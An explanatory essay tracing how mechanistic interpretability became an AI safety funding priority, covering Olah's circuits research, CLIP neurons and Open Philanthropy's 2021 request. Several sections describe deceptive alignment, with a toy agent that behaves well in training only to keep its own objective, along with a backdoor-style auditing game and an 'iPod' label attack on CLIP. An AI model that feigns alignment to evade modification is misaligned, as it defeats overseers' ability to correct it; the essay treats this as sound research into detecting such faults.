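# How interpretability became a funded AI safety priority around 2021

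## What is interpretability, and where did it stand in AI safety before 2021?

Interpretability is research that tries to understand how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Most of the progress in artificial intelligence since the early 2010s has come from neural networks, but the engineers who train them usually cannot explain how they arrive at a given answer. For years, only a few researchers focused mainly on this problem. The best known was Chris Olah, who worked on it at Google and then at the AI company OpenAI. In 2021, funders and new research organisations that worried about the safety of advanced AI began naming interpretability a priority. One of the funders was Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

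### Networks, features and circuits

A neural network is a long calculation made of small, similar steps. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes them through layers of units called neurons. In a common design, each neuron multiplies its inputs x₁ to xₙ by weights w₁ to wₙ, adds up the products and a constant b, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. In symbols, the output is max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). The weights and constants are the network's parameters, and a large network has millions or billions of them.

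*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explains that developers specify an objective function, which is a formula for scoring the network, and a learning algorithm then adjusts the parameters to improve the score. Training produces a very long list of numbers that performs the task. Unlike ordinary software, a trained network has no source code that a programmer can read to find out how it works.

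Researchers who look inside a network therefore search for structure in the numbers. A feature is a property of the input, such as a curve or a wheel, that a neuron or a direction across many neurons responds to. A direction is a particular pattern of activity, with some neurons high and others low. A circuit is a group of features and the weights connecting them that together carry out an identifiable computation. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (2019) describes a circuit that Olah's team had found in many vision networks. The network detects left-facing and right-facing dogs separately, then combines the two to recognise a dog facing either way. Someone who has traced that circuit knows something about how the network will treat new photographs.

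Mechanistic interpretability attempts to thoroughly reverse engineer a network's parameters into algorithms a person can follow. Explaining single decisions to users is a more modest goal. A bank customer whom a model has turned down for a loan may need only a rough approximation of the model's behaviour around her case to learn what counted against her. According to Hubinger, Olah had in mind something closer to decompiling a program. The resulting code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system, but it would be faithful to the network and people could read it. In the discussion under Hubinger's post, Gabriel Goh, a member of Olah's team, offered a working definition of "faithful": replacing the original network with the interpretable version should not affect final accuracy. He added that the team was not interested in interpretable approximations.

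### Alignment, and the trouble with testing

Open Philanthropy describes AI alignment as the problem of creating systems that "robustly try to do what their designers intended", even when those systems are much more capable than the designers. This is difficult because training scores a system's behaviour, and quite different goals can produce the same behaviour.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent, a program that acts in an environment, which learns to navigate mazes. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, but every door in training is red. An agent that heads for doors therefore earns the same reward as one that heads for anything red. In a maze with blue doors and a few red objects, the agent that seeks red things passes the doors without stopping. Testers will find this fault if they think to try blue doors.

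Deceptive alignment is when a model pursues other goals but behaves well in training because it is in training. A wider range of tests may not help in this case. In a toy example from the 2019 paper, an agent starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid. The designers want it to reach corner A, at the top left, but its own objective is to reach corner B, at the top right, in as many of the five episodes as possible. If it makes a wrong move in either of the first two episodes, the training process permanently changes its objective to A. After those two episodes, its objective can no longer change.

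Suppose the agent knows all this. If it goes to B in the first episode, it gets there only once. If it goes to A twice, it leaves training with its objective intact and reaches B in the remaining three episodes. The agent therefore best achieves its own objective by behaving as intended throughout training.

Hubinger and colleagues argued that for this to happen in a real system, the model must have an objective that extends beyond the next change to its parameters. It must also understand to some degree that training selects for a particular objective, and what that objective is, and it must expect the threat of modification to end eventually. They called the phenomenon hypothetical and distinguished whether these conditions are possible from whether they are likely. For instance, they acknowledged that it was unclear when training would favour such long-range objectives.

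A well-aligned model and a deceptive one both go to corner A in every episode they identify as training, so a tester should expect a long record of good behaviour from either. Tests can still catch a deceptive model that misjudges when it is safe to stop pretending. But as the model gets better at judging this, passing the tests becomes weaker evidence that it is aligned.

The two models differ internally. Whether a system is pursuing an objective, by which the paper means searching for options that score well on it, depends on the algorithm the system runs and can't be determined from its inputs and outputs alone. For example, a bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything. Someone who could read the algorithm might therefore be able to tell the two models apart when testing could not, which is the simplest reason for someone worried about deception to care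 about interpretability.

In 2019, the safety case for interpretability held only in principle. Hubinger and colleagues considered choosing among models by their internal workings, but judged such methods out of reach, mainly because the transparency methods of the day were too limited ("transparency" was then a common word for much the same subject). They also worried that the inspection process might have to be better at finding problems than the model was at hiding them.

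### A supporting topic

Three years earlier the subject had barely figured in the safety literature's best-known agenda. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out five research problems about accidents in machine learning:

- avoiding negative side effects
- avoiding reward hacking, where a system earns its reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose
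- scalable oversight, meaning supervision of work that is too expensive to check often
- safe exploration
- robustness when conditions differ from those in training

Interpretability is not among them, although Olah was one of the two lead authors. It appears near the end as "transparency", one of six "related problems" alongside privacy, fairness, security, abuse and policy. The entry is a single question about how people can understand what complicated systems are doing, with four citations, two of them to Olah's work.

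"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes all six related topics as urgent and promising, so leaving interpretability off its main list was not a snub. The omission probably reflects how Amodei and colleagues sorted problems, which was by where something goes wrong: the designer picks a bad objective, has a good one that is impractical to evaluate often, or trains the system on poor data. Not understanding a network makes all three problems harder to notice but is not itself one of them.

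In 2018 Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, divided safety into specification, robustness and assurance, which left more room for interpretability than the earlier scheme. Assurance covers understanding a system and keeping control of it. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) lists as examples whether people can interpret an agent's policy and whether they can switch the agent off safely.

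Open Philanthropy gave interpretability comparable standing in the list of research topics for its AI fellowship, which supports doctoral students in machine learning. Interpretability is the third of the list's three broad categories, after reward learning (getting systems to learn what people want) and reliability. Open Philanthropy reasoned that inspecting a model might show why it should or should not be trusted, help a human supervise it, and reveal problems that testing would struggle to uncover. A person who can read a system's learned reward function may also be able to tell whether it will motivate good behaviour. The list also singles out methods that would scale to very complex and capable models.

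The list is undated, but it names Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center, both founded in 2021, so this wording is from that year or later. It is weak evidence for what applicants read in the fellowship's early years, from 2018 to 2020.

### Olah's case in 2019

The fullest argument from before 2021 for interpretability as safety work is Hubinger's second-hand account of Olah's views on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever people can. Olah had helped create the DeepDream images at Google Brain, Google's research group for neural networks, and by 2019 he led OpenAI's Clarity team. Hubinger posted the account on 1 November 2019 because Olah's views "haven't really been recorded previously", and warned that it was his own interpretation. Olah replied under the post that it was pretty accurate, and that he had signed up to the forum to answer questions.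 He also credited the ideas to a separate intellectual community around *Distill*, the machine learning journal he had founded. Until then, the people who understood networks best seem to have had little contact with those who worried most about AGI.

Olah ranked auditing as the greatest benefit of interpretability. Before developers deploy a system, they use every interpretability tool they have to check what it learned. If it has learned a dangerous stand-in for the intended goal, they discard it and train another. Hubinger calls this a "mulligan", a golfer's free second shot, though he adds that developers should ideally run checks throughout development, not just before deployment.

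The Clarity team was trying to make such audits systematic, so that finding a fault would not depend on luck. It measured progress partly with an "auditing game", in which one researcher tampers with a network, for example so that it labels any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher receives only the altered network and must use interpretability tools to work out exactly what changed, without looking at the network's errors. Olah hoped that researchers who could reliably win this game could also find alignment faults.

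Hubinger wrote that auditing helps provided the AI is not actively trying to deceive the tools. The method as described in 2019 was therefore mainly a remedy for faults like the red-door one. It came with no assurance of working against deceptive alignment, where behavioural testing is weakest and an alternative is most needed.

Olah also thought that understanding models could help engineers design them deliberately instead of by trial and error. Trainers could reward a model for how it reached an answer as well as for the answer, though this might produce a model that only looks transparent. The most speculative idea was "microscope AI", which meant training a network to predict, never letting it act, and examining it to learn what it had discovered about the world. Olah doubted that microscope AI could compete with AI systems that act. He also accepted that better understanding would probably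 speed up AI progress, but was willing to bet that the good would outweigh the harm.

The main dispute was whether any of this was feasible. Hubinger reports that one of the biggest differences between Olah and many others in AI safety was that Olah believed very strong interpretability was possible. Olah's evidence was that better vision networks seemed to have clearer concepts. He found InceptionV1, a Google network from 2014, easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. He expected the trend to continue until networks reached about human level, after which their concepts would become increasingly alien.

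In March 2020, Olah's team began publishing detailed evidence in the Circuits thread, a series of articles on vision models in *Distill*. That November, the safety researcher Andrew Critch included interpretability in a ranking of research areas. Daniel Filan, another safety researcher, reviewed Hubinger's post for the forum's retrospective on 2019. He thought there were promising directions, but the new results had come from inspecting weights and neurons by hand, and he did not expect that to scale. He also thought the public evidence could not convince readers unwilling to defer to the optimists.

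### Money

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It began supporting AI safety in 2015, according to Coefficient Giving (2025), and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017).

In May 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended about $1,245,000 over five years for seven students in the fellowship, chosen from more than 180 applicants. A year later it recommended about $2,325,000 for eight students. It recommended about $2,300,000 for the May 2020 class of ten, chosen from more than 380 applicants.

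That comes to roughly $5.9 million for 25 people, or about $235,000 each over five years. The money covered every topic the fellows chose, so the three classes put at most this much into interpretability, and possibly far less. The total also excludes the most prominent interpretability work of the period, which Olah and his colleagues did as employees of Google and OpenAI.

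## What had the work on vision models shown by 2021?

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, opened the Circuits thread on 10 March 2020 with three claims about neural networks:

- **Features.** Features are the basic unit of a network. They correspond to directions, and people can study and understand them rigorously.
- **Circuits.** Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand rigorously.
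- **Universality.** Similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks.

Olah and his co-authors called their claims speculative. They compared them to three claims the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. One of Schwann's claims, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. They thought a strong claim was worth stating even if it might prove false. Most of their evidence came from InceptionV1, which sorts photographs from a collection called ImageNet into categories.

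### Do single neurons mean anything?

In 2020, researchers disagreed about what the neurons in vision models detect. Some thought it almost obvious that networks contain neurons for eyes or wheels. Others thought that networks mostly pick up texture, so that a supposed dog neuron might respond to fur instead. A dog neuron and a fur neuron are hard to tell apart because fur and dogs usually appear together, but an auditor who mistakes one for the other will wrongly predict how it responds to a hairless dog.

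In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tried to settle the question for ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1. They chose curves because nearly everyone already accepted that networks detect edges, because curves are only a modest step beyond edges, and because curves are easy to draw. They claimed that the neurons respond to curves themselves rather than to something that accompanies curves, that colour, brightness and texture make little difference, that the neurons have no other important function, and that together they cover every orientation.

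One test was feature visualisation, in which a researcher adjusts the pixels of a generated image to make one neuron fire as strongly as possible. Everything in the finished image is there because it raised the neuron's output, so the image shows a cause of the firing. For these neurons, the image was always a curve, even when the team rewarded the procedure for producing varied images.

A neuron might still behave differently on ordinary photographs, which rarely excite it so strongly. Nick Cammarata therefore sorted more than 800 ImageNet images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images with no curve. He did this without seeing how strongly one of the neurons had responded to each image. His labels matched the neuron's behaviour well at the extremes, and the images that excited it most were reliably curves facing the right way.

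The neuron's weak responses were harder to interpret. It fired in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and most of the images labelled as curves seemed to be ones where it fired weakly or not at all. Cammarata and colleagues attributed this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves, and for that reason did not publish the standard graph showing what share of curves the neuron detects. Instead, they weighted each response by its strength and found that curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's output.

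"Curve Detectors" argued that many of the other 45% of images contain faint curves that Cammarata missed. He had looked at so many curves that he was seeing afterimages. The researchers found the faint curves by visualising which neurons in the previous layer had driven each response. This is plausible, but a determined sceptic could object that it corrects a human's labels with pictures generated from the network.

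Drawn curves gave cleaner results and could raise a neuron's response to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. As the team rotated an image, one neuron's response fell while the response of the next neuron in the family rose. The drawings also revealed a weakness, since barely visible changes in a curve could shift the response by several standard deviations.

The coverage of orientations was also uneven, with two large gaps that some neurons help to fill by responding to two orientations at once. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) later presented evidence that the separate neurons are fragments of one continuous structure representing orientation. The discovery of curve detection still holds, but the individual neuron now looks less like the natural unit of analysis.

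Anyone might have guessed that a vision model would detect curves, but the same tools also worked on a feature that Olah's team had not predicted. This mattered because a method that could only find what researchers already expected would be of little use for catching surprises. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a family of fifteen neurons that respond when one side of a patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth, as when a hummingbird's head feathers stand out against a blurred background. The next layer uses these neurons mainly to help detect the boundaries of objects.

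### Reading an algorithm off the weights

Once researchers know what two connected neurons respond to, they can study what the weights between them do. In InceptionV1, a neuron takes its input from a small patch of the previous layer, and the network applies the same weights at every position in the image. Each connection between two features is therefore a small grid of weights, one for each position in the patch. The earlier feature contributes the sum of wᵢⱼaᵢⱼ over the patch to the later neuron, where aᵢⱼ is how strongly the earlier feature is present at row i and column j, and wᵢⱼ is the weight there.

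In InceptionV1, one neuron detects wheels and a neuron in the next layer detects cars. The weights from the wheel neuron to the car neuron are positive only at the bottom of the patch, because cars have wheels at the bottom. Olah gave this example in *Interpretability*, his text for Open Philanthropy's 2021 request for proposals (posted by Bergal and Beckstead, 2021).

As an invented example, the grid might be three by three, with weights of +1 along the bottom row and −1 everywhere else. Two wheels at the bottom of the patch, each detected with strength 1, would add 2 to the car neuron's input, while two at the top would subtract 2. The car neuron also receives input from features for car windows, which increase its input when the windows are at the top of the patch. From the grids for wheels and windows, a person can tell that the neuron looks for wheels below windows and predict that an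 upside-down car will activate it less. The person can interpret the wheel weights this way only if they know that the earlier neuron detects wheels.

The curve neurons follow a similar pattern. Each takes much of its input from cruder curve detectors in the layer before. The weights from crude detectors with the same orientation are positive and lie along a curve, so the later neuron responds to a short piece of curve at each point. The weights from detectors with the opposite orientation are negative along the same path. The whole pattern rotates from one curve neuron to the next, so someone who understands one of them understands most of the family. Olah estimated that this kind of symmetry reduces the work of understanding early vision by up to a factor of 50.

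These readings simplify the network slightly. Many of the connections pass through an intermediate step, and Olah and colleagues multiplied the weights into and out of that step together, which ignores one point where the network turns negative values into zero. They also set aside many smaller weights whose role they did not understand.

The largest circuit in *Zoom In* is the dog circuit that Hubinger had described in 2019. It spans four layers, and its left-facing and right-facing pathways inhibit each other. The network could have used a cruder method, such as detecting eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement, and the team was somewhat surprised that training had produced such an orderly circuit.

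Olah's team also tested the circuit directly. When they removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right. This is stronger evidence than a persuasive diagram, because the explanation predicts that specific error.

### Replacing the curve neurons by hand

A more demanding test is to build the circuit from scratch. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues did this for the curve detectors in *Curve Circuits* (2021). Olah wrote a small program to set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, using the same architecture as InceptionV1. He avoided looking at the original weights while writing it, which reduced the risk of copying them without understanding. The hand-built neurons responded to drawn curves of many sizes and orientations approximately as the trained ones did. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, and in late 2021 Olah described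 it as the largest anyone had reverse engineered.

The team also ran a preliminary experiment to test whether the rest of the network could use the hand-written detectors, since similar behavior on drawings did not show this. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had founded the Alignment Research Center earlier in 2021, reported the result in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (2021). By his account, the team first set the output of the curve neurons to zero, and the network's accuracy fell by 3.3%. They then replaced the neurons with the hand-written detectors, and the network recovered about half of the lost accuracy.

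Christiano thought this was the right approach. He wrote that if researchers could replace parts of a network without making it perform worse, that would be much stronger evidence than there is for anything else people think they know about neural networks. But he had several reservations about this result.

The sample was small enough that the recovery could have been noise, although Christiano doubted that all of it was. Recovering half is also hard to interpret because later layers developed with the curve neurons' signals present. Setting those signals to zero might do far more damage than training a network without such neurons, in which case a crude imitation that matched only some general statistics might also recover half the loss. Christiano wanted a substitute that worked at least as well as the original, which would be much harder to explain away.

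He also suspected that curve detection might be one of the easiest circuits, and that replacing even one randomly chosen neuron could be much harder. But he expected more work to produce much cleaner results. The team had put little effort into the experiment, and its version of the circuit worked only in greyscale, while the original network processes colour images. He suggested "finishing the job" on curves as a strong first project for newcomers to alignment research.

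Olah's own assessment was more generous. He wrote that researchers had roughly achieved full reverse engineering of curve circuits by all three definitions he listed: a theory of what every neuron does that researchers can verify layer by layer, an explanation of every parameter, and a working copy with hand-written weights.

"Roughly" is an important qualifier here. A copy that recovers half the loss suggests that Olah had understood the main idea of the algorithm, but it leaves out much of what the network gets from those neurons and falls short of Goh's 2019 standard of unchanged accuracy.

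### Do other networks learn the same things?

Universality, the claim that different networks learn similar features and circuits, would let researchers reuse what they had learned instead of starting again with each new model. *Zoom In* offered the least support for this claim, and Olah and colleagues called their evidence "anecdotal". They had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four vision networks of different designs, and a couple of low-level features in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet.

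They also explained why correlated neurons are not enough to show that two networks have learned the same feature. A neuron that detects fur in one network and a neuron that detects dogs' bodies in another can correlate strongly because they often fire on the same photographs. To make a convincing case, researchers have to establish that the neurons in both networks detect the same feature, and then show that similar weights produce it.

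*High-Low Frequency Detectors* made some progress on this. Olah's team found counterparts of the InceptionV1 neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. They then used a standard mathematical technique to split the weights feeding such neurons into two components. In InceptionV1, one component responds to fine detail in general and the other to smooth areas, and each detector has them on opposite sides of the image patch it covers. The team found the same two components, in similar arrangements, in AlexNet and in versions of InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50.

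There is decent evidence that different networks construct this feature in the same way. But it is an early and simple feature, and the networks were all image classifiers trained on photographs. Olah went further in the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, saying that a differently designed network is "literally learning the same weights". The published articles support something close to that for a few low-level features, but they had not shown it for dog heads or cars, or for anything in a language model.

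### What turned up in CLIP

InceptionV1 was already an old network when the Circuits thread began. In March 2021, Goh and colleagues published *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, which studied CLIP, a much newer OpenAI model that learns to match images with their captions. They found neurons that respond to the same idea in several forms. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him, and an image of the word "spider".

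Knowing what CLIP's neurons responded to led the researchers to a way of fooling the model. CLIP correctly labels a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, but if someone tapes a piece of paper reading "iPod" to the apple, CLIP labels it an iPod with near certainty. It's debatable how serious this mistake is, since the model had to choose a single label for a picture containing both an apple and the word "iPod", and better-worded prompts made the error much less common.

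The finding most clearly relevant to safety was that CLIP has neurons related to race, gender, age, religion, LGBT status, mental health, physical disability, pregnancy and parental status. Researchers could also trace some of these neurons' effects. A neuron for Asian culture made the phrase "I feel pressured" more probable, and an LGBT neuron made "I feel accepted" more probable.

Olah argued in his text for Bergal and Beckstead that research on bias tends to focus on a few categories, such as race and gender. He saw finding biases outside those categories as a proof of concept that mechanistic interpretability can reveal problems nobody had anticipated in state-of-the-art models.

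That seems fair but incomplete. This result came closer than any other vision result to the audits he had described in 2019. But a neuron for pregnancy is not a fault in itself, since recognising pregnancy is useful for captioning photographs. The harm depends on how the model uses the information, and the team traced only some of those uses. Most of the work used feature visualisation and example images to identify what neurons respond to. The team did not reconstruct CLIP's circuits as it had reconstructed the curve detectors.

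Goh and colleagues also could not explain some of CLIP's abilities. The model can often tell that a photograph shows San Francisco, and sometimes which part of the city, but they found no San Francisco neuron and no obvious combination of neurons, such as "California" plus "city". An auditor who inspected the neurons one at a time would not have learned that CLIP could do this.

### Neurons with several meanings

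One reason an ability can be hard to locate is that a single neuron can respond to several unrelated features, which is called polysemanticity. For example, one neuron in a late layer of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Its feature visualisations show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts separately, so it is not responding to some subtle quality that cats and cars share.

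Olah and colleagues called neurons with several meanings a major challenge for their approach. When a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the connection stands for 25 possible relationships, and nobody can read them separately. Olah later illustrated the problem with an imaginary audit for bias. An auditor who sees a "female" neuron excite a "nurse" neuron and inhibit a "doctor" neuron has probably found a problem. It is much less clear what it means when a "wheel/female/tree" neuron excites a "car/nurse/waterfall" neuron.

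InceptionV1 has a clean car detector in one layer. In the next layer, it spreads the information about cars across several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network has already separated cars from dogs, so the mixture can't be a failure to tell them apart. Olah's team called this superposition and proposed that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons.

The idea relies on geometry. A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Suppose the directions for "car" and "dog" overlap by 0.1, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means the same direction. If a later neuron reads the dog direction, a dog activation of 1 gives it a signal of 1, while a car activation of 1 gives it a signal of only 0.1. The network can tolerate this small error, especially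 if cars and dogs rarely appear in the same photograph.

In 2020 superposition was still a hypothesis, supported mainly by this example and the geometric argument, and only later work studied it systematically. But it already complicated the claim about features. A neuron with no clear meaning does not refute the claim, because the meaningful feature may be a direction across many neurons, and the team had no general way to find such directions. They hoped that someone would learn to "unfold" a network into a larger one with cleaner neurons, or to train networks that did not mix features.

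### How much of a network did anyone understand?

Olah wrote in 2021 that no one fully understood any non-trivial neural network. InceptionV1 was by far the closest to being fully understood, and he estimated that researchers had reverse engineered about 30% of its neurons.

The 30% figure depends heavily on what counts as understanding a neuron. Cammarata and colleagues had grasped the basics of the curve neurons at first glance, but the full investigation, which they expected to take a week, took months. The team can't have studied thousands of neurons that closely, and Christiano noted that there were very few examples of deep understanding outside low-level vision. The figure was probably closer to the share of neurons whose main function the team could describe.

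The curve circuit is a better measure of what thorough work had achieved, and it had only 50,000 parameters. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion, 3.5 million times as many.

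## What did Open Philanthropy ask for in 2021, and what did it fund?

In October 2021 Open Philanthropy offered to fund work on extending researchers' understanding from small circuits to large models. The offer was part of its *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, which was open to anyone. Applicants could ask for up to $1 million over up to two years. Proposals were due on 10 January 2022, a deadline Open Philanthropy later extended by a week.

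The request was for work on deep learning, meaning large neural networks, and it had four directions:

- **Measuring and forecasting risks**, such as abilities that appear unexpectedly as models grow.
- **Techniques for enhancing human feedback**, to produce good training signals for tasks that people find too difficult or expensive to judge.
- **Interpretability**, specifically the mechanistic kind.
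- **Truthful and honest AI**, meaning systems that avoid false statements and accurately report what they believe.

Applicants had two to five pages to describe their project. They also had to explain how its success would help avoid the failures Open Philanthropy worried about, or otherwise make humanity less likely to lose most or all of its influence over the future to power-seeking AI. Open Philanthropy warned that it would examine this explanation critically, so scientific interest alone was not supposed to be enough.

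Asya Bergal and Nick Beckstead, who ran the request, had asked for comments on an incomplete draft in August. Open Philanthropy then planned a maximum of $750,000 and a deadline of 1 December. Bergal and Beckstead had written detailed documents for only two directions, measuring risks and human feedback. For interpretability, they had a one-paragraph summary and a placeholder for the link to a longer document. In the comments on the draft, one of them called the request an experiment that Open Philanthropy might not repeat.

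Judging by the draft, Open Philanthropy had chosen interpretability by August, before posting the detailed case for it. Bergal and Beckstead wrote that they were unlikely to add or remove directions at that stage, and the interpretability summary went into the final request word for word. The summary already used ideas from the Circuits thread. Its suggested research included mapping small structures in networks to algorithms that people can understand, and studying neurons that respond to several unrelated features.

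### Which failure was interpretability meant to catch?

Bergal and Beckstead thought it plausible that AI systems would do the vast majority of productive work more cheaply than people later this century. They worried that systems more capable than humans would acquire undesirable objectives and seek power in pursuit of them. Developers might try to prevent this by having people evaluate a system's behaviour and training it on their verdicts. The request described four ways that could go wrong:

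- **Inadequate human feedback.** The behaviour is too complex, or its consequences too slow to appear, for people to evaluate it well.
- **Deceiving human evaluators.** The system does things during training that look good to people but have bad consequences.
- **Competent misgeneralization.** The feedback is good and the system behaves well in training, but in a new situation it keeps its abilities and pursues the wrong objective.
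- **Deceptive misgeneralization.** This is another name for deceptive alignment.

The interpretability summary refers to competent misgeneralization. The agent that learned to seek red things instead of doors is a simple case. More feedback on mazes with red doors would not have corrected it, because it already behaved correctly there, but someone who could read its algorithm might have noticed the problem.

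The August draft of the request treated deceptive misgeneralization as a special case of competent misgeneralization, so the interpretability summary's reference to competent misgeneralization covered both. The final version made deceptive misgeneralization a separate item, but Bergal and Beckstead left the summary as it was. Read literally, the final request therefore links interpretability only to failures that don't involve deception. This was probably an editing accident, because the accompanying detailed text discusses deception directly.

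The request as a whole centered on human feedback. In a footnote, Bergal and Beckstead mentioned that a system's internals might instead be used to argue that its objectives would stay acceptable even when people could no longer provide feedback. That would be a much more ambitious use of interpretability than catching what the evaluators missed, and the request did not focus on it.

### Olah's argument

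Chris Olah wrote the detailed text on interpretability, and Bergal and Beckstead posted it on 29 October 2021. They said they posted it themselves so that Olah would not be committed to answering comments.

Olah began by dividing safety problems into known and unknown ones. Known problems are those that developers can easily anticipate or see in the model's behaviour. Developers can test for these, and Olah thought it reasonable to hope that human feedback would fix them. Unknown problems are those nobody thought to test for, and people can't give feedback on faults they haven't noticed. Olah thought it was much less clear how developers would deal with these.

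Even if developers anticipate a problem, they may not know whether training has discouraged it enough. The model might behave well in training and then fail in an unfamiliar context. The extreme case is deceptive alignment, which Olah called a "treacherous turn", a term he took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

He then compared this with ordinary software, where programmers test their code but also use code review, careful engineering and sometimes systematic verification to deal with problems that tests miss. They can do these things only because they understand the code, and nobody understands a neural network in that way by default.

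Olah proposed treating the network's parameters as the assembly instructions of a complicated program. Assembly instructions are the low-level steps a processor carries out, and they are very hard to follow without the source code. If researchers could turn the parameters back into algorithms that people understand, they might catch safety problems the way programmers do.

He cited the Circuits thread as evidence that this could be done, at least on a small scale. The CLIP neurons for attributes such as religion and pregnancy were his evidence that it could reveal something unexpected. He treated bias as a proxy for a much broader class of safety problems, one that researchers could study in models that already existed.

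The early steps of this argument are hard to dispute. Tests do miss things, and a model that deliberately passes them would be an extreme example. The comparison with code review is shakier. Programmers write source code partly so that other people can read it, and reviewers usually know what each piece is for. A trained model comes with no names or comments, so reviewing it is more like working out what a stranger's compiled program does, which is possible but slow. Researchers found unexpected neurons in CLIP, but that is only a modest precedent for catching a treacherous turn, because they had no reason to think the model was concealing anything.

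### What would count as a good project?

Olah thought the best proposals would most likely resemble the Circuits work, though he was open to others. He set six requirements:

1. The research should map a network's parameters to algorithms that people can understand.
2. Rigorous understanding of a narrow part of a model is better than looser understanding of a whole one.
3. The methods should be able to discover algorithms nobody anticipated, without assuming in advance what the network computes.
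4. They should work on standard, widely used networks.
5. They should have a plausible path to a full mechanistic understanding.
6. They should plausibly scale to complete understanding, given enough human effort. For instance, the work should not grow exponentially with the size of the model.

These requirements exclude much of what other researchers called interpretability. Probing, a common technique, trains a small classifier to detect a chosen concept in a network's activity. A probe can show that information about grammar is present, for example, but the researcher has to think of grammar first, and the result doesn't explain how the network uses it. Methods that highlight the pixels behind a decision don't turn parameters into algorithms either.

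A method met the scaling requirement if the work it took grew in proportion to the size of the model, even if the total was impractical. For example, a researcher who could explain 50,000 parameters (the size of the curve circuit) in a month would need 3.5 million months, or about 290,000 years, to explain GPT-3. Olah accepted that using many people or automating the work might ultimately be crucial, but he thought these approaches might be hard to study at the time. Paul Christiano, in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, also favoured studying tiny parts of networks without worrying too much about scale.

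Olah's "aspirational goal" was for someone to fully reverse engineer any modern network, such as an image classifier or a language model. He gave three possible definitions of success.

Under one definition, researchers have a theory of what every neuron does and can prove it layer by layer, which Olah called a "proof by induction". They assume their theories of the neurons in one layer are correct, then show that the weights produce the features they claim to find in the next. If each step holds, starting from the pixels, the whole theory holds. The theory can also cover directions instead of neurons. Olah liked this definition partly because researchers could use the same procedure to verify certain safety claims.

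Under another definition, a theory must explain every parameter. For example, the position of wheels on a car explains the pattern of weights from the wheel neuron to the car neuron. But people can often find a reason for a number they have already seen, so Olah said that the theory would ideally predict parameters before anyone looked at them, or predict what happens when someone changes them. He admitted that both are difficult. Even with a complete understanding of a circuit, the effects of changing a parameter are often not simple to predict.

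The remaining definition is a working copy with handwritten weights, like the one Olah made of the curve detectors. Passing this test is good protection against self-deception, but two networks can behave alike on every image tested and still differ on others, so it matters how thorough the comparison is.

Olah would also have accepted a network designed to be interpretable, if it performed as well as a normal one and was as easy to train. He hoped that a single complete success would make society much more willing to invest in this kind of work. Even then, researchers would be far from his ultimate goal of a general method for networks of any size and sophistication.

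### The research he proposed

The simplest projects continued existing work by finding and explaining new features and circuits. Olah recommended this to newcomers because they could be fairly sure of finding something interesting. He also thought that interpretability research risked becoming "untethered", with people describing things that don't match what is going on in the model, and that expressing a finding in terms of circuits was a way to check it.

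He added that each discovery would help with later models, because features and circuits are "often universal". The published evidence on universality did not justify that much confidence.

Olah considered scale the main weakness of the approach. He suggested looking for patterns that would simplify the job, as the symmetry of the curve detectors had. Neurons in language models might also come in large families, and researchers could understand each family all at once. Or networks might divide into modules, only some of which matter for safety.

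To show what a big success might look like, he imagined a finding that only 0.1% of a model is responsible for social reasoning, and that any attempt to mislead people would show up in that part. Researchers would then have much less to study, but 0.1% of a model the size of GPT-3 is still 175 million parameters, 3,500 times as many as in the curve circuit, so they would need simplifications of both kinds.

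Another group of projects dealt with polysemanticity. Olah asked whether anyone could measure it automatically, without people judging each neuron or assuming in advance which features exist. He also asked whether it decreases in larger models or models trained on more varied data, and whether training with sparser weights or activity would help. He repeated his team's hope of "unfolding" networks.

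Two of Olah's smaller suggestions were closely tied to safety. Models sometimes improve abruptly at a task, such as arithmetic, as they get bigger, and a larger model might acquire a safety problem just as suddenly. Olah wanted to know what changes in the circuits when this happens. He also proposed "model diffing", named after the tools that show programmers which lines of code changed between two versions. If most circuits carry over from one model to the next, an auditor would only have to examine the differences.

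He ended up with five questions of particular interest for safety:

- What controls whether a language model produces true or false statements?
- How far does a model represent social interaction, or the beliefs and emotions of the people in a conversation?
- Is the model deliberately deceiving its users?
- What happens inside a language model when it picks up a new task from examples in its input? One possibility is that it has learned to run a search for options that score well on some objective, which would have significant safety implications.
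- How do large language models store facts? If people could get at a model's knowledge directly, they would not have to rely on it to be truthful.

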